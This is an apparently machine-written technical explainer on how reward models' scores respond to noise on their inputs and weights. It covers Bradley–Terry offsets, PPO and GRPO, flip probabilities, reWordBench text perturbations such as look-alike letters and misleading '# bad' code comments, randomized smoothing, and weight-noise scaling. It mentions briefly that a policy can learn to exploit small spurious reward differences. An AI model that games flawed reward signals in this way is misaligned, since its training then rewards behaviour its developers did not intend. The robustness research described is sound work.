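# Sensitivity of reward models to noise on their inputs and weights

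## What a reward model's score means and which changes matter

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response, which may be text or an image, and outputs one number, the score, that rates the response's quality. Reward models became a standard tool through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to fit human preferences. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses that score highly. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several candidate answers and to filter training data.

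All of this relies on the scores being reasonably stable. If a faint change to an image, or rounding the network's weights (the parameters set by training), can make a bad response score higher than a good one, then training may reinforce responses for reasons unrelated to their quality. Researchers test for this by adding small random numbers, usually drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, to the reward model's inputs or weights and recording how far the scores move. Whether a change of 0.3 is large depends on the model's units and on what the developer wants to use the score for.

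### Training on pairs

Most reward models for text start out as language models. In the usual construction, described in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the language model turns the prompt and response into a long vector h, its hidden representation. The score is r = u·h, where u is a second vector, called the "linear head", that training also fits. The training data contain no target scores, only prompts, each with a response that a person chose and one that the person rejected.

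The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the choices to the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference r_A − r_B is the margin. People should prefer A half the time when the margin is 0, about 73 percent of the time when it is 1, and about 95 percent when it is 3. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all pairs.

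Adding a constant c to every score for one prompt leaves the margin unchanged, because (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B, so the loss and its gradient don't change either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) note in *Poolwise* that even when the constant differs from prompt to prompt, the Bradley–Terry loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking of responses within each prompt stay the same. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the converse, that Bradley–Terry scores, where they exist, are unique up to an additive constant. Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own free constant, called the offset.

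The average score therefore doesn't show which response people prefer. Unless someone sets it by hand, it depends on the initial weights and on how the network happens to generalize across prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) notes that adding a constant to every score doesn't change the reward model's loss, and describes how OpenAI used a bias term to give human-written demonstrations a mean score of 0 before InstructGPT's reinforcement learning began. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports the same step. Different reference texts would have put the zero elsewhere, so a noise-induced change expressed as a percentage of the average score means very little.

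The scale of the scores, a positive factor that multiplies all of them, is less arbitrary. Doubling every score makes the predicted probabilities more extreme, which changes the loss. But the data may determine the scale only loosely. If a network ranks all its training pairs correctly, increasing the scale keeps lowering the loss, so the final scale depends partly on when training stopped.

Some reward models learn from ratings instead of comparisons. Their loss penalizes the squared distance between score and rating, so the rating scale determines both the offset and the scale of the scores. Raw scores from two reward models can therefore fall in very different ranges. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, used two well-known models to score answers to a request to name a Wimbledon 2019 winner. Skywork V1 scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah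 at −19.3, while ArmoRM scored the same two answers at 0.084 and 0.032. Both answers are correct, so ideally each model would have given them the same score. A shift of 0.05 in one score would be negligible for Skywork V1 but would nearly close the gap between ArmoRM's scores.

### What each use takes from the scores

How much any of this matters depends on what happens to the score next. The table covers five common uses.

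| Use of the score | Effect of an offset on one prompt's scores | Effect of a change of scale | Noise that reaches the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | None | None | Changes that displace the top response |
| PPO with a baseline and a KL penalty | None, once the baseline has adapted | Same as a weaker or stronger penalty | Changes in margins, relative to the penalty |
| GRPO with division by the group's standard deviation | None | Almost none | Changes in margins, relative to the group's spread |
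| Reward-gradient training of image models | None | Larger or smaller gradients | Changes in the slope of the score |
| Fixed acceptance threshold | Changes what passes | Changes what passes | Any change that carries a score across the threshold |

In best-of-n selection, a developer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing every score with its cube or its rank would not change which response is kept.

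PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the reinforcement learning algorithm of the InstructGPT work. It looks for a policy, meaning the language model in training, that maximizes

E[r] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting model, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalised. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, while a smaller one allows more drift in exchange for higher reward. The best possible policy takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the starting model towards high-reward responses. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies every term by the same e^(c/β), which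 the rescaling removes. During training, PPO subtracts a baseline from each score, an estimate of the expected score for that prompt, so a constant offset cancels. But the estimate comes from a network that is still learning, so a large offset can disturb the early steps, and centring the scores beforehand is an easy precaution.

Changing the reward's scale does affect training, because multiplying r by α turns r/β into αr/β, just as dividing β by α would. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates this mismatch for values of α between 1/16 and 64. With α above 1, the intended objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell, because the effective penalty was too weak. With α below 1, the reward levelled off much lower. Changing the learning rate cannot fix either case, because the objective itself is different. However, trainers often adjust β during training to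 hold the KL divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes, and that should offset much of any change of scale.

The scale of the scores also affects how fast a policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy very slowly if the scores of the policy's likely responses are close together. Multiplying all scores by c multiplies their variance by c², so the paper normalizes scores in its experiments before comparing reward models.

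GRPO (group relative policy optimization) builds such a normalization into the algorithm. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives each response the advantage

(r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a small constant),

the version that *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) applies to robot control. Take four responses with scores 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3. Their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four responses with scores 0, 10, 20 and 30 get the same advantages. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would scramble the first group and leave no visible trace in the second, even though the second group's average is only 15 and the noise is the same size. The division has an awkward side effect, too. In a group of equally good responses it enlarges whatever small differences remain, and Viswanathan and colleagues argue that a policy can learn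 from such differences and exploit them. (Some versions of GRPO skip the division, and then the scale matters again, as in PPO.)

An image generator can be trained more directly, because it and the reward model form one differentiable chain. A trainer can compute how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel and adjust the generator to raise the score. This reward-gradient training uses only the slope of the score with respect to the input, so adding a constant to the score has no effect. But a small, rapid fluctuation in the score can change the slope a lot. Suppose the score contained an extra term 0.01·sin(1000z), where z is the brightness of one pixel. The term changes the score by at most 0.01, so it would hardly affect best-of-n selection, but it changes the slope by up to 10. A reward model can therefore look stable in a test that compares scores and still give poor gradients.

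Of the uses in the table, only a fixed threshold depends on the absolute score. A developer who filters a data set by keeping every response that scores above some value depends completely on the offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose thresholds that kept 30 percent of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a collection of responses with human helpfulness ratings. For five of six reward models, the same thresholds kept 26 to 35 percent of the other half and 46 to 60 percent of HelpSteer2, a related collection.

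Their experiments also suggest that the offset a trained reward model gives each prompt can reflect response quality, at least on the data set they used, although the pairwise loss does not constrain it. They subtracted from each score the mean score of separately generated responses to the same prompt, which leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged, and then kept the top 30 percent of responses across all prompts. For all six models, the responses kept this way were less helpful on average than those kept using the original scores, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest drop came from a model trained on pairwise preferences. The offsets still give no information about which of two responses to the same prompt people prefer.

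### Four things called noise

Papers on reward models use the word "noise" for at least four different things, and results about one are weak evidence about the others.

Input noise changes what the reward model reads, such as the pixels of an image, the compressed "latent" version of an image that some generators work on, the state vector of a simulated robot, or the vectors that represent the tokens of a text. Weight noise changes the network's parameters. In both cases the experimenter chooses the size of the disturbance, but the reward model's own computation determines how the score changes. Two common techniques have effects similar to weight noise. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, which shifts each one slightly through rounding rather than at random. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units inside the network. Viswanathan and colleagues score each response four times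 with a dropout probability of 2 percent and use the variation among the four scores to measure uncertainty.

To add score noise, an experimenter computes the reward model's score r, adds a random number to it, and passes the sum to the training algorithm. This can show how much noise the algorithm tolerates, but it shows nothing about the reward model, because the random number would be the same for any other reward model.

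Label noise arises in the human choices, before the reward model exists. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models the chance that an annotator ranks two responses correctly as a sigmoid of the gap between their true scores, so mistakes are most common when the responses are nearly equal in quality. Label noise influences which network training produces, but one cannot tell from the labelers' agreement rate whether that network will react strongly or weakly to a disturbed pixel.

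The subject here is the first two, noise on inputs and noise on weights.

### When noise reverses a preference

In best-of-n selection, and in any comparison of two responses, noise does damage only by reversing the order of the responses' scores. Such a reversal is called a flip, and its probability can be calculated from two numbers.

Let A and B be responses to the same prompt with margin m = r_A − r_B, and suppose that m is positive. Noise changes the two scores by e_A and e_B, so the margin becomes m + (e_A − e_B). Write e for the difference e_A − e_B. The order flips when e is below −m. If e has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, then e/s has a standard Gaussian distribution, and the chance that it falls below −m/s is Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For negative m the argument is the same with A and B exchanged.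 Hence

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / s).

A pair whose margin m equals s flips about 16 percent of the time. The rate falls to 2.3 percent at twice s and about 0.1 percent at three times s, and it approaches 50 percent as the margin shrinks towards zero. Neither an offset nor a change of scale affects these rates, because the offset does not enter the formula and the change of scale multiplies m and s by the same factor, which cancels.

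The formula assumes that the noise leaves the margin unchanged on average. Noise that tends to pull scores together will flip more pairs than Φ(−|m|/s) predicts for the same s. Using one value of s for a whole test set is a further simplification, since the noise affects some pairs more than others. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, derive the same formula for quantized reward models, where it predicts somewhat more flips than occur.

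The quantity s is the standard deviation of the noise in the margin, and one cannot read it off from how much the individual scores move. By the usual rule for the variance of a difference,

s² = Var(e_A) + Var(e_B) − 2 Cov(e_A, e_B).

The covariance is zero if each response gets its own independent draw of noise, as when an experimenter disturbs two images separately. Viswanathan and colleagues assume this and add the two variances. With weight noise, the same disturbed network scores both responses, so the changes in their scores have a common cause. For example, suppose a linear head has independent noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to each entry of u, and the hidden representations of A and B both have length 100, with a cosine of 0.98 between them. Each score then moves with a standard deviation of 1. The margin moves by the dot product of the noise vector and (h_A − h_B), which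 has length 20, so s is only 0.2. For a margin of 0.4, the flip probability is 2.3 percent. Ignoring the covariance would give an s of 1.41 and a flip probability of 39 percent.

When e_A equals e_B, s is zero and no pair flips, however much the scores change. If a disturbance of the weights lowered every score by 5, best-of-n selection would not change, but a filter with a fixed threshold would start rejecting responses it used to keep.

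## Adding noise to the inputs

The flip formula uses s, the standard deviation of the noise in the margin, which an experimenter has to measure. For input noise, this means scoring the same responses with and without noise. The result depends on several choices that are easy to overlook and that differ between published tests.

### Running the test

Noise should be added where the disturbance being studied would occur, so noise that simulates camera grain should be added to the pixels, and noise that simulates an image generator's small errors should be added to the latents. Most tests add independent noise to each number, although some real errors accumulate. *GenFlowRL* (2025), which rewards a robot for moving objects along predicted paths, adds a Gaussian random walk to those paths, so an early error carries over to later points.

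The effect of a given noise level depends on the scale of the input. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 produces visible grain on pixels that run from 0 to 1 but is invisible on pixels that run from 0 to 255. If a state vector combines joint angles in radians with positions in metres, each entry needs its own noise level, for example 5 percent of that entry's standard deviation across the data. Several levels are worth testing, from barely noticeable to destructive, because a single level can't show where the scores begin to degrade.

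The exact formula for adding noise matters too. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu et al., 2026) tested reward models for robots on images computed as (1 − α)·image + α·noise. With α = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the image also loses a tenth of its brightness and contrast, which may cause some of the change in score.

Each input needs several draws of noise. With K draws, the estimated variance of one score has a relative standard error of about √(2/(K − 1)), which is 47 percent for 10 draws and 14 percent for 100. Ten draws are enough for an average over a thousand pairs, but they give only a rough estimate for any single pair.

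The experimenter also decides whether the two responses in a pair get the same noise draw. If they do, part of the noise's effect may cancel in the margin, making s smaller. A shared draw suits noise that affects both responses alike, such as a fixed pattern of sensor noise, while independent draws suit errors that arise separately in each image. This choice mostly doesn't apply to text, because two responses of different lengths have no matching positions outside the prompt.

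The clean and noisy inputs should go through the reward model in the same run, with the same numerical precision and with dropout off. A large network's scores can shift slightly when only the batch size changes. Scoring the clean inputs twice shows how much of the measured change is not caused by the noise.

### Predicting the variance from the gradient

For small noise, the gradient predicts the result. Let x be the input, ε the noise, σ its standard deviation and g the gradient of the score with respect to x. Near x the score is almost linear, so

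r(x + ε) ≈ r(x) + g·ε, and therefore Var(r) ≈ σ²‖g‖².

By the same reasoning, the variance of the margin is s² ≈ σ²(‖g_A‖² + ‖g_B‖²) when the two responses get independent noise draws, and s² ≈ σ²‖g_A − g_B‖² when they share one. The second expression is zero if the two gradients are equal. Estimating the variance this way takes one backward pass per response instead of many noisy forward passes.

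The linear estimate fails when the slope changes within the range of the noise. For example, the ripple 0.01·sin(1000z) from the example of reward-gradient training has a slope that reaches 10. For noise of standard deviation 0.1 on z, the estimate predicts that this term alone could move the score with a standard deviation of 1, but the term never exceeds 0.01. The estimate is too low where the slope is close to zero and the curvature is not. The second-order term of the expansion adds ½σ⁴·tr(H²) to the variance, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. It also shifts the average score by ½σ²·tr(H), whereas the linear estimate predicts no shift. An easy check is to halve the noise level, which reduces the variance to a quarter if the linear estimate holds.

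### A thousand pairs of images

The fullest published test is in an appendix by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*. Their reward model, DiNa-LRM, is built on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator that learned to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise in steps. DiNa-LRM scores latents that still contain some noise:

x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·ε,

where x_0 is the clean latent and t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (nothing but noise). The network also receives t as an input. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from the test set of HPDv3, a collection of human choices between images, and scored every pair 10 times at each of five noise levels.

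The variation ratio measures how stable the decisions are. For one pair, let p be the share of the 10 draws in which the image that people chose gets the higher score. The variation ratio is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so it is 0 if all draws agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. The table gives the published averages and adds a last column with the mean margin divided by the square root of the score variance.

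| t | Variation ratio | Mean margin | Score variance | Mean margin / standard deviation of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.267 | 0.000657 | 10.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.564 | 0.00453 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.023 | 0.929 | 0.0239 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.029 | 1.252 | 0.118 | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.063 | 1.405 | 0.225 | 3.0 |

The score variance grows about 340-fold from the lowest noise level to the highest. Yet at t = 0.8, where the latent is four parts noise to one part image, only about 6 percent of draws go against the majority for their pair. The model therefore looks much less stable at t = 0.8 when judged by its score variance than when judged by its decisions.

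Much of the discrepancy comes from scale. During training, DiNa-LRM's predicted probability that people choose A over B is

Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(2(2t² + 0.01))).

The divisor is 0.14 at t = 0.01 and 1.61 at t = 0.8, so the same confidence requires a margin 11 times as large at t = 0.8. Training therefore increases the scale of the scores as t rises, which increases their variance without changing any decision. The mean margin grew about fivefold. The standard deviation of the score increased by a factor of 18 in raw units, but by a factor of 3.5 relative to the mean margin.

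The variation ratio has blind spots of its own. It compares noisy draws with one another and never with the clean input, so a pair that noise reverses in all 10 draws counts as perfectly stable. For that reason it is not a flip rate. An average of 0.063 also leaves open whether most pairs are slightly unsteady or a minority are close to a coin toss. The second seems nearer the truth here. If the two images received independent noise, s at t = 0.8 would be about 0.67, and a pair at the mean margin would come out the wrong way less than 2 percent of the time. Pairs with much smaller margins probably supply most of the disagreement. (In training, both images of a pair got the same noise. The appendix does not specify whether they also did in this test, and with shared noise s could be smaller.)

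Decisions can be consistent without being correct. The variation ratio was lowest on almost clean latents, but accuracy, which Liu and colleagues measured as agreement with human choices, peaked at t between 0.3 and 0.7 and was lower at both t = 0 and t = 0.8.

The table's results may not generalize to other reward models, mainly because DiNa-LRM was trained on noisy latents, with t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A latent at t = 0.8 is an ordinary input for this network, which also receives the noise level as a number. The same latent would be far from the training data of a reward model trained only on clean images, and the appendix has no evidence about how that model's scores would behave. The same caution applies to *GenFlowRL*. Its robot policies performed about as well with disturbed paths as without, but its reward also came from training on noisy paths.

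### Pixel noise on robot video

Ji and colleagues tested several reward models that judge how far a robot has progressed in a task. The benchmark, RoboPulse, contains 1,800 pairs of moments from the same episode, and the reward model has to tell whether the later moment is closer to the goal or further from it. The most accurate model, Robo-Dopamine, averaged 0.83 on clean frames, 0.81 with α = 0.05 and 0.75 with α = 0.10. A second model, VLAC, went from 0.71 to 0.69 and 0.66. The loss was uneven. At α = 0.10 Robo-Dopamine fell from 0.89 to 0.84 on simulated scenes but from 0.81 to 0.68 on videos of human hands, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the greater visual variety of the real footage. (Elsewhere in the paper the same model reaches 0.99 on clean simulated scenes, so the drops are safer to use than the levels.)

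A drop in accuracy can understate a model's sensitivity to noise. Noise turns some correct decisions into wrong ones and some wrong ones into correct ones, and accuracy reflects only the difference. Robo-Dopamine's drop of 8 points means that noise changed at least 8 percent of the decisions, and perhaps many more. A scorer near chance also has little accuracy to lose. One comparison method, which measures the similarity of two images with the CLIP network, scored 0.57 both on clean frames and at α = 0.10. It may be robust to noise, or it may have been too poor at judging progress for noise to make it much worse.

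### Why text is harder

A language model replaces each token with its embedding, a fixed vector from a table, and in normal use the network only receives vectors from that table. Adding Gaussian noise to an embedding produces a vector that doesn't belong to any token, so the noisy input doesn't correspond to any text. Adding slight noise to a photograph, by contrast, results in the kind of image that cameras often produce.

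In high dimensions, the real token nearest to a noised embedding is usually the original one. Suppose embeddings have 4,096 entries, the closest other token lies at distance 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 per entry. The noise vector then has a length of about 3.2, three times the distance to the neighbouring token. But its component towards that neighbour has a standard deviation of only 0.05, and it would have to exceed 0.5 to make the neighbour closer than the original. The network therefore receives an input quite unlike its normal ones, even though the nearest text is unchanged.

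Embedding noise is still useful for training and testing. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (2020) adds it to word and image embeddings during training, as a simple way to try to make a model more robust. As a test, embedding noise measures the slope of the score around one text, and the noise level can be adjusted. But a steep slope in a direction that no change to the text can produce may never matter in practice.

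The alternative is to rewrite the text. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) starts from RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model should score a better response above a worse one, and applies 28 transformations that should not change the order of the two responses. Some are fixed templates, such as adding a random web address. Others imitate everyday noise, including typing errors and machine-generated paraphrases. The rest target code, mathematics or safety questions. The paper reports results for ten leading reward models, seven that output a score and three that generate a verdict as text. The table shows the percentage of pairs that three of the scoring models ranked correctly before and after selected transformations.

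| Transformation | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append a random Twitter handle | 92 → 90 | 89 → 88 | 85 → 84 |
| Delete one word | 91 → 89 | 88 → 86 | 83 → 79 |
| Delete a character in 30% of words | 91 → 88 | 88 → 82 | 83 → 72 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 |
| Replace letters with look-alikes | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 |
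| Swap the answer formats of two maths solutions | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 |

Random guessing would give 50%. When a letter is replaced with a look-alike, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin one, a human reader sees no difference, but the computer stores a different character and the network receives different tokens.

Code gave the largest drops. When Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to each line of the correct program and "# good" to each line of the wrong one, a model called GRM-Llama3.2-3B fell from 96 percent to 10. With "# bad" on both programs it fell only to 90. The common disturbance largely cancelled in the margin, as it can with a shared draw of noise. (The cancellation can fail. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B still dropped from 80 to 60 when both programs carried the comment.)

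The scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 transformations. Even where accuracy barely changed, Wu and colleagues found large changes in the scores themselves. However, they passed the raw scores through a sigmoid to make the models comparable, so the size of a change depends on the offset of the raw scores. A shift of 1 in the raw score changes the result much more near 0 than near 10.

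They then trained a reward model with an added penalty, α·(r(response) − r(paraphrase))², which discourages different scores for a response and its paraphrase. The average drop in accuracy across all transformations fell from 15.3 points to 7.9 on ordinary conversations and from 20.7 to 15.8 on mathematics and code, although the extra training data contained only paraphrases. However, accuracy on the original conversations fell from 93.6 percent to 90.5. When used to pick the best of 64 answers or to choose training examples, the penalized model led to outputs that a judge preferred to those from a normally trained model in up to 59 percent of comparisons. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases, so similar preferences in the judge and the penalized model may account for part of the margin.

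Rewriting tests a reward model on text it could receive in use, which embedding noise never does. However, rewriting has no noise level, because there is no common unit for a paraphrase and a typing error. The results therefore do not form a curve, and one cannot extrapolate from them to smaller changes. It is also hard to keep the meaning fixed. Wu and colleagues checked some of the machine-made versions by hand but had no guarantee that they matched the originals, and a paraphrase that makes the better response slightly worse would justify a changed ranking. Several transformations, including the code comments, deliberately favour the wrong response, so their results are closer to a worst case than to the effect of random noise.

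### Averaging over noise

Noise can also make a decision more stable, if one averages over it. In randomized smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an input and the most frequent label becomes the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far this answer can be trusted. For a pair of responses there are two labels, "A scores higher" and "B scores higher", a reduction to classification that Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also use before they apply the idea to a reward model's weights. If A scores higher in at least a share p of noisy copies, with p above one half, then no change to the input shorter than

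R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority decision. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function, and length means the ordinary Euclidean length over both inputs together. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius R is 0.58.

The proof is a worst-case argument. Moving the input by a vector δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that label a share p of the original cloud as A, the one whose share falls the most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. Because this is the worst case, the guarantee needs no assumptions about the network.

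The radius is related to the gradient estimate. If the margin m is linear in the input, with gradient g, then p = Φ(|m| / (σ‖g‖)). The noise level σ cancels, so the radius becomes |m|/‖g‖, which is exactly the distance to the nearest point where the order reverses. In this linear case, a flip rate under random noise and a guarantee against the worst small change carry the same information, but for a curved function they can differ widely.

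The guarantee covers the majority decision over noisy copies, not the original reward model, whose decision may still flip after a tiny change to a clean input. In practice p is also estimated from a finite number of draws, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, and a certified decision can still be wrong.

The protected region is also small. Using noise with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within radius 0.5 for 49 percent of images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. For a typical image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, that noise has a length of about 97, nearly 200 times the certified radius. With σ = 1, they could certify only 12 percent of images at radius 3, and ordinary accuracy fell from 67 percent to 44 percent.

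A reward model's majority vote is also useful only if the model works on noisy inputs. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) explains that this usually requires training a model from scratch, and describes a practical alternative called denoised smoothing, which cleans each noisy copy before classification. Protecting the score itself, instead of the order of two scores, is more complicated. The theorem for this case, which Cohen and colleagues cite from later work, requires outputs between 0 and 1. Raw scores are unbounded, and passing them through a sigmoid makes the result depend on the offset again.

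For text, the certified region would be a ball around a list of embeddings. Replacing one word moves the input by the distance between the two words' embeddings, so the guarantee covers even a one-word change only if the ball's radius exceeds that distance.

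## Adding noise to the weights

Weight noise avoids the main difficulty with adding noise to text, because the reward model still reads real sentences. Some similar changes to the weights happen in practice, for example when a developer stores them with fewer bits. Weight noise also tests whether a model's preferences depend on the exact weights that training happened to reach. But a single draw of noise disturbs every score at once, which affects how to run the test and interpret the result.

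### Choosing weights and draws

An experimenter can add noise to all layers or only to the linear head, the vector u in the score u·h. Testing the head alone takes little compute, because the network computes each response's h once and every further noise draw needs only one dot product per response. But the head is a tiny part of the model. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) built a reward model with a 2,048-parameter head from Gemma-2B, a language model with roughly two billion parameters.

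Adding noise to all layers requires a full forward pass for every response under every draw of the noise. Adding noise to one layer at a time shows which layers are most sensitive. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) tested the layers of DistilBERT, a small language model they had trained to find names in text. They found that the earliest layers were the least robust.

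If a reward model was fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), it is safer to merge the LoRA matrices into the full weights before adding noise. LoRA freezes each weight matrix and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to the frozen one. Noise on the thin matrices can produce only a small share of the possible changes to the full matrix. Li, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Flat-LoRA* that a model can look stable under changes to the thin matrices while its training loss still rises steeply when the full weights change in other directions.

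Rounding can invalidate the test at low noise levels. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the possible values for a weight near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.00002 would be rounded away more than 99 percent of the time, so both the addition and the scoring need 32-bit precision. Memory is less of a problem, since one can store the random number generator's seed and regenerate the noise when needed, as Li and colleagues do during training.

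Every draw should score the same fixed set of pairs, and both responses in a pair should be scored with the same noisy weights. The number of draws matters more than it does for input noise. With input noise, each pair gets its own draws, so errors average out across a thousand pairs. A draw of weight noise affects every pair. If it raises the scores of long responses, it does so throughout the test set, and adding pairs doesn't average out that error. The error bar on a flip rate should therefore come from the spread across draws, with each draw counted as one observation.

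### Setting the noise level

The simplest choice is to use one absolute noise level for all weights. Jankowski and colleagues did this with small image classifiers, each with one hidden layer of 64 units. They trained networks from 100 random starting points, added a uniform random number between −a and a to every weight, and compared a with the standard deviation of the weights. Accuracy fell to near chance once a was well above that standard deviation. Networks that had learned to separate similar-looking classes, such as the digits 7 and 9, lost more accuracy than those with an easier task.

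The same absolute noise level can affect the layers of a large network differently. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 is as large as the typical weight in a layer whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, but only a tenth as large as the typical weight where that standard deviation is 0.2. The effect also grows with the layer's input width. If a unit receives the input vector x, adding independent noise with standard deviation a to its weights changes its output by a random amount with standard deviation a‖x‖. This doubles when the number of inputs quadruples and their typical size stays the same.

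A more basic problem is that the size of a layer's weights can be arbitrary. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying all weights into a hidden layer of ReLUs by a positive number α, and dividing all weights out of it by α, leaves every output the same. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this to argue against the idea that networks generalize better when their training loss is flat around the final weights. For any minimum where the loss has some curvature, they could construct a network with identical outputs and arbitrarily large curvature.

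The rescaling argument applies to a reward model's score as well as to the training loss. If a hidden unit's input, incoming weight and outgoing weight are all 1, noise of 0.05 on both weights moves the output with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Multiplying the incoming weight by α = 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 leaves the output at 1, but the same noise now moves it with a standard deviation of 0.50. An experimenter who used the same absolute noise level for both networks would conclude that the second is seven times as sensitive, although they compute the same function. Noise of 5 percent of each weight gives a standard deviation of about 0.07 in both networks.

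Two consecutive linear maps allow the same rescaling, and transformers contain such pairs. In an attention layer, for example, multiplying the value matrix by α and dividing the output matrix by α leaves the reward model's scores unchanged.

Li and colleagues set the noise in proportion to the weights entering each unit. Their standard deviation for a weight in row i of a matrix W with n inputs is

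σ‖W_i‖ / √n,

which is σ times the root-mean-square weight in that row. For inputs that average zero, this raises the variance of each unit's output by a factor of 1 + σ², however wide the layer is. In their language experiments σ was 0.05, so the noise was 5 percent of a typical weight. (They added it while fine-tuning, to improve accuracy on new data, and did not test reward models.)

Even this rule does not remove the problem completely. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that rescaling individual neurons can still change measures of flatness. For example, one can multiply a single unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. Each outgoing weight shares a row with many weights that stay the same, so the row's noise level hardly changes and the shrunken weight gets too much noise. The table compares four rules.

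| Noise level in proportion to | Does rescaling a whole layer change the result? | Does rescaling one hidden unit change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one absolute level) | Yes | Yes |
| The typical weight in the layer | No | Yes |
| The typical weight entering each unit | No | Yes |
| Each individual weight | No | No |

The last rule barely disturbs weights near zero. Rounding to an evenly spaced grid does disturb them, so a test meant to imitate such rounding should set the noise level by row or by layer instead. A comparison between two reward models needs to use the same rule for both.

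### The linear head in full

For the head, one can work out the effect of the noise exactly. Add independent Gaussian noise of level a to each entry of u, and call the noise vector ε. The score changes by ε·h, a sum of independent terms ε_i h_i with variances a²h_i². The variance of the sum is a²‖h‖², so

standard deviation of the score = a‖h‖,

standard deviation of the margin = a‖h_A − h_B‖.

The earlier example of a disturbed head had a = 0.01, representations of length 100 and a difference of length 20. If the difference has length 10 instead, each score still moves with a standard deviation of 1.0, but the margin moves with a standard deviation of 0.1. The vector h_A is the midpoint of the two representations plus half their difference, and h_B is the midpoint minus half their difference, so the noise acting on the midpoint shifts both scores equally and leaves the margin unchanged.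 In this example, that common shift accounts for 99.75 percent of the variance of each score.

Raw score error can therefore greatly overstate the harm. How much of the error cancels depends on the model and the prompt, but it is easy to check by computing the ratio ‖h_A − h_B‖/‖h_A‖, which doesn't require adding noise.

The two standard deviations, 1.0 and 0.1, are no more absolute than any other result at a fixed noise level. Language models usually multiply the entries of h by learned factors just before the head. If one multiplies those factors by 10 and divides u by 10, the scores stay the same, but noise of 0.01 now moves them by 10 and the margin by 1. Only the ratio between the two survives. Setting the noise in proportion to the head, with a = σ‖u‖/√d for a head with d entries, removes the ambiguity. The margin is ‖u‖ ‖h_A − h_B‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between u and h_A − h_B,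 so

|m| / s = √d · |cos θ| / σ.

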